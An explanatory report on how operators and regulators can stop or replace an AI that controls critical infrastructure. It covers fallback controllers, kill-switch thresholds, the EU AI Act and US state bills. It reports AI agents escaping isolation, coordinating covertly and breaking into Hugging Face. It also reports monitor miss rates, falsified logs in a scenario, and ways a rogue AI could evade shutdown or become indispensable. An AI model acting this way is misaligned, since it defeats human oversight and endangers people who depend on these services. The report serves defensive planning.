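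Cutting the links preserves more evidence and keeps the intruder from reaching other substations, but the controller can still open breakers until the crew arrives. If the controller can stop safely, the company should probably cut the links and switch the controller off within the same few minutes, and send the crew at once. If it cannot stop safely, the company has to accept the risk that it will open breakers during those 40 minutes.

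On site, the crew turns a switch that gives control to the panel. This switch must physically disconnect the controller's commands. If the controller itself reads the switch's position and decides whether to obey, the intruder may be able to ignore the switch. The crew then installs a spare controller with software from an offline copy, closes the flaw that let the intruder in, and compares the new controller's readings with those of the instruments on site. The crew reconnects the controller to the control room only after completing these steps.

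The choice changes if the intruder may also have reached the relays. A short circuit could then destroy the transformer, and replacing it could take more than a year. The company should move as many customers as it can to neighbouring substations, warn the hospital and switch the substation off until the crew has checked the relays. If there were four voting relays and the intruder had reached only one, the company could leave the power on.

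Recovery also depends on how many substations have the same controller. If the company has 60 such substations and 12 crews, and each replacement takes four hours, the work takes 20 hours, not counting travel or sleep. The company also needs 60 clean controllers, or a way to clean the old ones safely. Until a crew arrives, each substation has to run without its controller or with one that nobody trusts. The company can keep most of its customers supplied during that time if it knows which substations serve hospitals and waterworks and sends the first crews there.

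## Stopping an AI that runs the function

The intruder in the substation played no part in supplying electricity, so the company lost nothing by removing it. But a company may deliberately put an AI in charge of its equipment and later discover that the AI acts in ways nobody intended. Switching off the AI then removes the equipment's controller, so the supply continues only if another controller takes over in time.

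### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers faced this problem long before the current generation of AI, because they wanted to use software too complicated to prove correct. Their solution was the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes in its traditional form. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the equipment. A fallback controller does the job less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify beforehand. A monitor, which they also verify, selects which of the two is in control.

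Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a basic version of the procedure, which repeats at short intervals:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates what state the equipment would be in after carrying out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could keep the equipment safe from that state onwards.
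4. If so, the equipment carries out the command. If not, the monitor discards it and the fallback controller takes over.

If the fallback controller can keep the equipment safe at the start, the equipment stays safe however long the procedure runs. Every command that passes the check leads to another state the fallback controller can handle. The equipment never carries out a command that fails the check, so it is still in a state the controller can handle.

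This proof makes no assumption about how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can replace an AI with a newer version without repeating the proof. The proof covers an AI that is trying to cause an accident, as long as the AI can affect the equipment only through the commands it proposes. If the AI can also change the monitor's software or the monitor's measurements, the proof does not apply.

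Designers also have to decide when the advanced controller gets control back. Some monitors return it as soon as the danger has passed. Others wait for a further condition, such as a person's approval. Waiting is better if anyone suspects the AI caused the danger.

### Braking before an obstacle

A car shows why the monitor has to act early. Say an AI is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller can only brake, at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. If v is the speed, a the deceleration and τ the delay, the car needs a distance of

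d = vτ + v²/(2a).

That is 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres of braking, or 50 metres in all.

| Distance to the obstacle when the monitor switches | Result |
|---|---|
| 60 m | the car stops 10 m short |
| 50 m | the car stops just in front of the obstacle |
| 40 m | the car hits it at 36 km/h |
| 30 m | the car hits it at 51 km/h |
| 10 m | the car hits it at 72 km/h, before the brakes respond |

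If the monitor switches when the car is 40 metres from the obstacle, it is half a second too late, and the car hits the obstacle at half its original speed. Nothing has visibly gone wrong at 40 metres, because the car has not touched anything, so a monitor that waits for a visible problem will always switch too late.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe "recoverable". It describes a common way to set the switching point by adding a margin for how far the system can move between two checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at 52 metres, or slightly earlier in case the AI accelerates.

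The calculation depends on the assumed road conditions and on something applying the brakes. On a wet road where the brakes achieve half the deceleration, the car needs 90 metres to stop. A monitor set for a dry road would switch at about 50 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at 51 km/h. If somebody cut the power to the AI and nothing applied the brakes, the car would roll on, and even 90 metres would be far too little.

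### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In aviation this approach is called run-time assurance, and the advanced controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system, which the air force had begun installing less than two years earlier, predicted a crash. It rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

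The standards organisation ASTM has since published F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. It allows several fallback controllers for different dangers, such as the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These controllers can conflict. For example, a climb away from the ground may take the aircraft into a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft may then cross another boundary.

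Simplex also works for systems that cannot stop. A car's fallback controller can bring it to rest, an aeroplane's can fly it in a circle clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft's can put it in a safe orbit. The fallback controller only has to reach a condition that it can maintain until somebody decides what to do next. An aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs low, so circling has a grace time too.

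People may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In test flights, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. After these flights, the designers decided that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash. Infrastructure operators would also have to choose how early a monitor should intervene. Switching away from the AI early leaves more margin for error, but if the AI saves money and the monitor keeps removing it from control, managers will be tempted to loosen the limits.

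### What the fallback controller needs

A waterworks needs enough stored water to cover a handover, just as a vehicle needs enough distance to brake. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI controls the pumps of a town that uses 300 cubic metres an hour, and staff need four hours to reach the pumping station and take over. The monitor must call them before the tank falls below 1,200 cubic metres. If the AI has let it fall to 600 and somebody switches the AI off, the town will have no water for two hours. An AI can save money by predicting demand well enough to run with smaller reserves, but the fallback controller would need those reserves.

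The recoverable states of a waterworks or a power grid are also much harder to work out than those of a car. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that working out these states is what constrains safe switching. The monitor removes the AI needlessly if engineers underestimate the range of recoverable states, and switches too late if they overestimate it. For complex systems, Hobbs and colleagues favour simulating the fallback controller's response while the system is running. These forecasts become less reliable over longer periods, and a four-hour handover would need a long forecast.

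The fallback controller must also be independent of the AI. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback controller run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the AI, a crash of that system could stop all three. Weiss and colleagues mention later designs that also handle operating system faults, but a separate computer is easier to reason about, particularly if the AI might be tampering with the shared one.

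An AI and its fallback controller can also share a weakness if they rely on the same measurements. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not act if it detects a failure in a system it depends on. This prevents a wrong manoeuvre but leaves an unconscious pilot without protection. A fallback controller for infrastructure should have at least a few sensors of its own, on a network the AI cannot reach.

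If people are the fallback, the company has to schedule practice in manual operation, because they will have little reason to practice if the AI works well for years.

### What AI controls today

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025, includes a table of established and potential uses of AI. In most of them, the AI informs people rather than acting itself. Machine-learning models predict when equipment will need maintenance, check for early signs of a fault and make recommendations to operators. Companies mostly use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in their business offices, on data that may come from the plant. But some local controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, and suppliers are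 building devices with models that predict grid frequency.

Bailey, an associate professor at the US National Intelligence University, describes much more autonomy in a column for HSToday. He writes that utilities use AI to decide how to route power across thousands of substations, but he names no utility and cites no source. The column is a reasonable warning but weak evidence of current practice. CISA's table mixes existing uses with possible ones and gives no numbers, so it remains uncertain how many grid operators let an AI act without a person's approval.

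In a better-documented case, Google announced in 2018 that an AI was directly controlling the cooling in some of its data centres. The local control system checked the AI's instructions against safety limits, and staff could return to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time. This arrangement is close to the Simplex design. It also shows that companies were already willing to give an AI direct control, at least where the ordinary controls remained in place and shutting down a data hall would endanger nobody.

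### What the agencies recommend

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. It warns that when an AI acts directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology because of concerns about their reliability.

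Human approval works for decisions that can wait, such as when to fill a water tank. When a function can go wrong within seconds, as grid voltage did in Spain, people are too slow to step in, so the fallback has to be automatic.

The guidance calls for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to "traditional automation or manual" control, and for thresholds at which this should happen. Operators should plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and check its output against other sensors and what they can see and hear themselves. They should also agree with suppliers on when they can disable a product's AI features, and ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. If it doesn't, a company that cuts its outside links to contain an intruder might lose its controller too.

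Of the rules and proposals compared here, these principles deal best with a system that has no safe stop, because their aim is to let the AI fail "without disrupting critical operations". However, they are voluntary, and they include no time limit for the handover and no advice to keep enough in reserve to complete it. A company could follow them, keep its old controller in working order and still switch to it too late.

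### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

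The system in that sentence is the AI, but as Kopetz observed, safety depends on the object that the computer controls. An AI that saves its data and shuts down in an orderly way has halted, but if it was holding a grid's frequency steady and nothing has replaced it, the grid is in danger. The article seems to assume that a safe halt exists.

A sensible regulator could still apply Article 14 to a system with no safe stop. The overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they may intervene instead of halting the AI. A button that hands the grid to a verified fallback controller and then stops the AI would fit the wording well, but Article 14 does not expressly require a fallback controller. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, lets providers use technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, to make a system robust, but leaves the choice of method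 to them.

It is also unclear whether these articles apply to an AI that runs the function. RTR, the Austrian regulator, explains that AI in infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component in the electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure sector. Air traffic control is not on this list.

Whether the Act requires a stop button for an AI depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". *Recital 55*, a passage from the Act's explanatory introduction reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the classification by the danger to life and health if such components fail. It describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. An AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, the example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*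 page, fits this description. An AI that steers a grid does not, because the grid needs it to function. On this reading, the Act would require a stop button for the fire-alarm AI but not for the grid controller.

The Commission's guidance also supports a wider reading. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can qualify as a safety component because its malfunction would endanger health, safety or property, even if it was built for another purpose. A grid controller would easily meet that test. The question remains open, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them, and the guidelines on infrastructure are still a draft. The wider reading makes more sense for safety because it would cover the AI systems that are hardest to remove, which most need a removal plan.

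The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Infrastructure companies keep equipment for decades, so a private operator that installs an AI controller in 2027 might run it for a long time without having to meet Article 14.

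### California and Montana

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled. Before a shutdown, they would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The bill recognised that a shutdown can do harm, but it placed the duty on the developer, who may not know which waterworks depend on its model. It did not require waterworks to have a fallback. A developer who discovered in an emergency that a water supply depended on a rogue model would have had to either leave the model running or shut it down and endanger the water supply, with no way to reduce either danger.

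Montana came closer to solving this. As introduced, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Like the California bill, it would have required them to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause. It would also have required a fallback mechanism and a plan for continuing operations without the AI, which companies would have had to test and review every year. This last requirement matters most for a system with no safe stop. The bill's main weakness was the phrase "reasonable amount of time", because the time allowed should depend on the function's grace time.

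Legislators removed all three requirements before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* says the change softened a shutdown duty into a policy requirement. The change is easy to miss because the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the law under a title that mentions "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

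The final text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST. The company has to develop this policy "after deploying the system", although a fallback is much easier to build before an AI takes over the function. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets the requirement. The duty covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define.

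Under this Act, a Montana waterworks could let an AI run its pumps, write the policy afterwards and employ nobody who can run the pumps without the AI. A careful company could still use its policy to plan and test a fallback, and other rules may require one for particular equipment.

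## Whether a rogue AI would be safe from containment in such systems

A waterworks where nobody can run the pumps without the AI has made that AI very hard to remove. If it began to act outside human control, the town's need for water would protect it. A rogue AI that broke into a plant from outside might gain the same protection. The worry amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. An automatic defender may take only actions that people can later undo without lasting harm.
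2. Some systems cannot stop without such harm.
3. A rogue AI could enter the controllers of these systems, or become necessary to them.
4. Nobody could then remove the AI without stopping the system.

If all four premises hold, the defender has to either tolerate the AI or do damage. Premise 2 is true of flight controls, gas pressure in winter, a paralysed patient's breathing and other functions that people need without interruption. The rest of the argument is less certain.

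### When stopping is worth the harm

Premise 1 sounds prudent because alarms are often wrong. To see when it is right, let p be the probability that a threat is real, D the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, and C the harm from stopping the system. Stopping costs C whether or not the threat is real. Carrying on costs pD on average. The defender should therefore stop when

pD > C,

or, put differently, when p is greater than C/D. This assumes that stopping prevents all the harm from the threat.

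The threshold for shutting down varies widely. If stopping a packing line for a day would lose a factory €5,000 of output, and an intruder in the controls might do €1 million of damage, the factory should stop the line when the probability of a real intruder is above 0.5 per cent. The threshold can be much higher for a group of hospitals with 400 patients in its beds. Severe ransomware attacks in the American Medicare data caused roughly 15 extra deaths per 1,000 such patients, so shutting down all the computers might cause about six deaths. This figure is probably too high for a typical hospital, because Medicare patients are mostly old. If an intruder would kill 15 people, the hospitals should shut down only if the probability is above 40 per cent.

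Both organisations have the same alarm. It goes off on 95 per cent of days with an intruder and on 1 per cent of days without one, and there is an intruder on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, the alarm goes off on 95 days with an intruder and 999 days without one, so the probability that any one alarm is real is only 8.7 per cent.

| | Packing line | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from stopping (C) | €5,000 | 6 deaths |
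| Harm from a real intruder (D) | €1,000,000 | 15 deaths |
| Stop if p is above | 0.5% | 40% |
| Expected harm from carrying on after an alarm | €87,000 | 1.3 deaths |
| Better response to one alarm | stop | keep running and investigate |

The factory can safely let the alarm stop the line automatically, but the hospitals need better evidence before they shut down. A second alarm of the same quality would provide it if its errors were independent of the first one's. If both went off, the probability of a real intruder would be about 90 per cent, and the hospitals should shut down.

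They can also lower C. If practised paper procedures and spare equipment cut a shutdown's expected deaths from six to one, the threshold would fall to 6.7 per cent, and a single alarm would be enough to justify shutting down. A fallback helps before anyone uses it, because it lets defenders act on weaker evidence.

Premise 1 is too strict as a general rule. European grids automatically disconnect customers when the frequency falls too low, even though a power cut can do lasting harm. This is justified because the frequency measures the danger almost directly, so p is close to 1, and because operators have only seconds to act. An intrusion alarm is weaker evidence, since software has to infer an intrusion from unusual activity. Premise 1 also applies only to automatic defenders, so people may still decide to stop a system when the evidence is good enough, even if that does some harm.

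### False alarms as a weapon

If the hospitals in the example let the alarm shut down their computers, false alarms would do so about once every 100 days. At six deaths per shutdown, that is about 22 deaths a year. Real intruders, if nobody stopped them, would kill between five and six people a year, about a quarter as many.

An intruder could make this worse by setting off the alarm on purpose. They wouldn't need to control any equipment, because the defender's own response does the damage. The 8.7 per cent figure would no longer apply, since it assumes that false alarms happen by chance. A second alarm helps little if the intruder can trigger both. After a series of false alarms, staff may start to ignore them or switch the system off, as one pilot predicted for the F-16's collision avoidance system.

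Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a kill switch for AI models could itself cause disruption and economic harm if someone triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards.

For a system that is damaging to stop, the trigger should therefore rely partly on physical measurements that an intruder in the computers cannot alter, and a person should confirm the decision if there is time. If there isn't, the system should automatically switch to a fallback controller. A false alarm then reduces efficiency somewhat, and an intruder gains little by causing one.

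### What AI agents reached in 2026

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it use tools and accounts to carry out a task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* reports that, in a separate incident,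 OpenAI's agents used a public wiki to communicate with one another.

Neither a model-sharing platform nor a wiki controls physical equipment. Some experts also reject the idea that the agents rebelled. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the isolation was "extremely lax" and that the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack an example of negligence.

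If they are right, better isolation would prevent many such incidents, and an AI would also be less likely to take refuge in a hospital deliberately, since it would need some reason to protect itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and worries more about rogue AI than Misra does, concedes that an AI might have no clear motive to break into a hospital. But an agent could also end up in a pumping station while carrying out a badly worded task, and the operator would still have to remove it.

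People using AI have come closer to reaching industrial controls. In January, attackers used Anthropic's AI model Claude against a Mexican water utility but failed to breach its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter based on official reports, that no cyberattack has yet blacked out the American grid or taken control of a gas pipeline in the United States.

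Smaller physical attacks do happen. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states within six months, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

Laboratory results are more worrying. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, set AI models against an isolated copy of a factory's control network, and the models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. In the last test, they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control equipment. However, the firm had told the models to attack, and they needed a person's approval before doing anything physical.

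The study that Yeni Şafak describes, by the security company Frenos, provides weaker evidence. The best models produced workable attack plans in about 90 per cent of attempts, but only on paper or in simulations, and they sometimes assumed access they did not have. Frenos stresses that the study did not show an AI choosing targets or attacking without human direction.

So an AI could plausibly get into a controller, but these reports contain no case of one doing so by itself in a working utility. A controller could more easily come to depend on an AI, because this requires no break-in. A company only has to install the AI, let it work well for some years and let the alternatives deteriorate. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

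Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few leading models. Switching off one of those models would then be a common-cause failure. If 200 small waterworks used it to run their pumps, they would all need people to take over on the same day, and many might be counting on the same contractors.

### Switching off the AI's own computers

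An AI that has taken over a pump is usually running on computers elsewhere. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that the most capable current models need massive data centres, and that few places in the world could host them. A rogue AI could leave a small program in a pump controller and send it commands, but the model would stay where it was. A defender could switch off the model's computers, cut the controller's outside links and then replace the controller. The pumps could keep running throughout if staff or a second controller took over.

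Operators have already done the local part of this against a human intruder. In November 2023, a message announcing a hack appeared on the controller of a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. As Hammer recounts, the operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. The intruder lost access to the controller, and the two townships the station serves still had water. Such a small station is weak evidence about a large grid, but the case is a clear counterexample to premise 4.

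AI companies are preparing to shut down AI agents that behave dangerously. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the emergency procedure that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

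This default makes sense for research agents. The company loses only some computing time by pausing them, so C is small and even a low probability of danger justifies a pause. If the same rule applied to an AI that controlled a grid with no fallback, it could cause a blackout whenever an investigation took 31 minutes.

The 30 minutes may also be too long, since the fastest run in Booz Allen's laboratory took about half that time. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this assessment already knowing about the attack.

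A monitor may also miss an attack. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials each. The monitor missed 20 of them in every trial and reliably caught only eight. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. The absence of an alert from such a monitor is therefore weak evidence that an AI is behaving well. If investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI is misbehaving, and the monitor misses half of all attacks, getting no alert lowers that chance only to about 5 per cent.

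An operator can stop part of an AI system and leave the rest running. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and block the agent's credentials. A hospital could use a similar tool to stop an agent that orders supplies without stopping the one that reads scans. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

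*Homeland Security Newswire* proposes giving agents no access to critical infrastructure until they pass a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders them to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach its systems. It should test them as a team, because the July agents did things together that individual tests could have missed. An infrastructure operator should also check that the water keeps flowing during the drill, because testing the agents alone would not show this.

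### Where pulling the plug may fail

Aguirre fears that an agent could rent computers from another company, under an account whose owner doesn't know the agent is there. "They can't unplug you," he told Gulf News. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet could be six to twelve months away. Thickstun considers this unlikely anytime soon. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model could copy itself to other systems.

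Much depends on how large a computer the AI needs. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a model could run in many smaller and less visible places. They add that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. This may be compatible with Thickstun's view, since an agent's tools and instructions are small programs that can move easily even if the model they call cannot. Finding and stopping the model would then disable the agent wherever its other parts were.

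Colgan and colleagues set out six steps for stopping an AI, from mildest to most drastic. The last column of the table adds what would happen to a hospital that kept its records in the same data centre.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | developer, user company | the AI hides what it does | none |
| Cut its network access and credentials | developer, cloud provider | it has credentials nobody knows about | little, unless the hospital uses the AI |
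| Switch off the model | developer | copies run on other companies' computers | loses whatever the model did for it |
| Switch off the data centre | data centre operator | the operator refuses, or nobody can reach it | loses its records |
| Order network companies to disconnect the data centre | network companies | one missed connection is enough | cannot reach its records |
| Cut the electricity | utility, grid operator, government | backup power takes over | none until the backup power runs out, then loses its records |

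The batteries and generators that keep a data centre running through a power cut would also keep a rogue AI running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They conclude that American officials could not quickly and lawfully stop an AI by cutting its electricity, and that they would realistically have to force a shutdown through the courts, which takes time.

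In the main scenario, a firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while giving the firm falsified logs. The developer has no control over the adapted version. The scenario supports premise 4 less strongly than it seems to, because the agent runs in a data centre and not in the hospitals. If the data centre switched off the right computers, the agent could no longer act on the hospitals' systems, and the hospitals' own equipment would keep running. The hospitals would still have to remove any access the agent had left behind.

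Several bills in the US Congress would help with part of this. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to halt them, according to IT Brew. That would cover the developer's own computers but would not settle who may stop a model inside another company's product. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

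### When the AI shares computers with a hospital

Premise 4 is most plausible if the AI runs on the same computers as a system that cannot be stopped safely. For example, a data hall might have 400 racks of servers, 40 of which handle patient records and ambulance dispatch for a region. A rogue AI could be running on one of the 400 racks without anyone knowing which one.

If the AI ended up on its rack by chance, a good first step is to switch off the 360 racks that can be stopped without hurting anyone. This costs money but has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the AI. An AI that had chosen its rack for protection would be on one of the other 40, so this step would not stop it.

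The operator can still replace the 40 racks one at a time. Staff install the hospital's programs on a spare rack from clean copies, transfer the current data after checking it, and wipe the old rack, which becomes the next spare. At two hours per rack, this takes 80 hours, or eight with ten spare racks and enough staff. The racks not yet replaced must have no access to the clean ones, or the AI could copy itself onto them. Spire uses much the same method to clean its replicas while the grid stays under control.

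Replacement turns the choice between tolerating the AI and doing damage into a question of time. Let B be the number of hours the replacement takes and h the harm the AI is expected to do per hour in the meantime. Tolerating the AI until then costs hB, so the operator should shut everything down immediately only if

hB > C.

If an immediate shutdown would kill six people, as in the earlier example, and the replacement takes 80 hours, the operator should shut down immediately if the AI is likely to kill more than one person every 13 hours. If the replacement takes eight hours, tolerating the AI until then is better unless it would kill more than one person every 80 minutes.

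The AI's protection therefore lasts only as long as the replacement takes. An AI that only shares the hospital's computers might be safe for hours or days. Clean computers aren't enough if the hospital depends on the AI itself, for instance because it decides where to send ambulances and no dispatcher can do the job any more. The region would then have to find and train dispatchers or buy another system, which could take months. The argument is strongest for an AI that people have made indispensable, and operators can prevent this dependence by keeping a fallback controller or trained staff.

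It is weaker for an AI that has broken in, except when the AI has also reached the backups and the clean copies. B could then be very long, unless the operator keeps tested copies offline.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the more optimistic approach of stopping a dangerous AI when it tries to do harm. If this worked, it would also protect against people who use an AI for an attack, because the defence would not depend on who controls the AI. But it is difficult, and nobody has shown how to do it against an AI much more capable than its defenders.

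### What officials asked for in RAND's exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated how a government might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played senior national security officials advising the US president. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts.

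The players first heard that a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but they did not know who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computers around the world.

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down the affected equipment but doubted the government could do it. They asked which systems they could stop individually and whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. To answer, they would have needed an inventory of such equipment, arrangements with the companies that make and run it, and perhaps shutdown switches and manual backups. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since an intruder might control the software. Two groups discussed the risks such switches would pose to security and civil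 rights.

The players also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. They had none, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. That is a poor substitute, because it ranks sectors by their importance to the country and doesn't show which functions can stop. A power company's billing office and its frequency control belong to the same sector, but only the billing office can stop for a week. A useful list would give the grace time and the fallback for each function, and mark those that nobody may unplug until the fallback is running.

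Players in the exercise knew that their emergency measures would harm the economy and society, but they also could not estimate how much, so they had to decide without knowing C in the stopping rule. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Some suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others objected that this could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

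These requests show what experienced people found they lacked when they had to decide quickly. They are not evidence about how an AI would behave, because the organisers had decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide. The exercise also did not test whether selective shutdown works. The players' doubts are still informative, because many of the players would have known if the government had a good shutdown plan.

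### Shutting down the internet

Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch was "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. Vermeer (2025), a RAND researcher who also worked on the exercises, examines such a shutdown in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considers an AI that threatens a catastrophe and has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world. He looks only at measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. The others are nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs.

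An internet shutdown would be meant to keep the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer finds that a shutdown would do great harm, because industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control all rely on the internet. It would also probably be incomplete, because the network has many alternative routes and few central points, and a capable AI might find connections that people had missed. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each computer and organise this without the internet.

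The stopping rule needs a small change to cover such a measure. If stopping prevents only a share e of the damage, it is worthwhile when

p × e × D > C.

If the threat is certainly real and a shutdown would prevent 30 per cent of the damage (an invented figure), D must be more than three times C to justify the shutdown. Both C and e are very uncertain here, and nobody can measure them with a trial run.

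Preparation would reduce C. Waterworks and hospitals that could work for three months without outside connections, as the Australian government recommends, would suffer much less from an internet shutdown. The shutdown would also cut off an AI that needed a distant data centre from any controllers it had taken over, though programs it had left on them would keep running.

Vermeer thinks the explosions in space would probably do too much damage and might provoke a nuclear war. The AI tools seem more promising to him, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too. He concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so he emphasises prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis.

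This is the best support among these studies for the idea that a rogue AI could be beyond containment, but the number of places the AI runs in would protect it more than the importance of any one of them. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres. Where defenders know their targets, he expects such measures to do less damage than a global one and probably work better. For an AI in a single utility, the outcome depends much more on whether that utility has another way to run its equipment.
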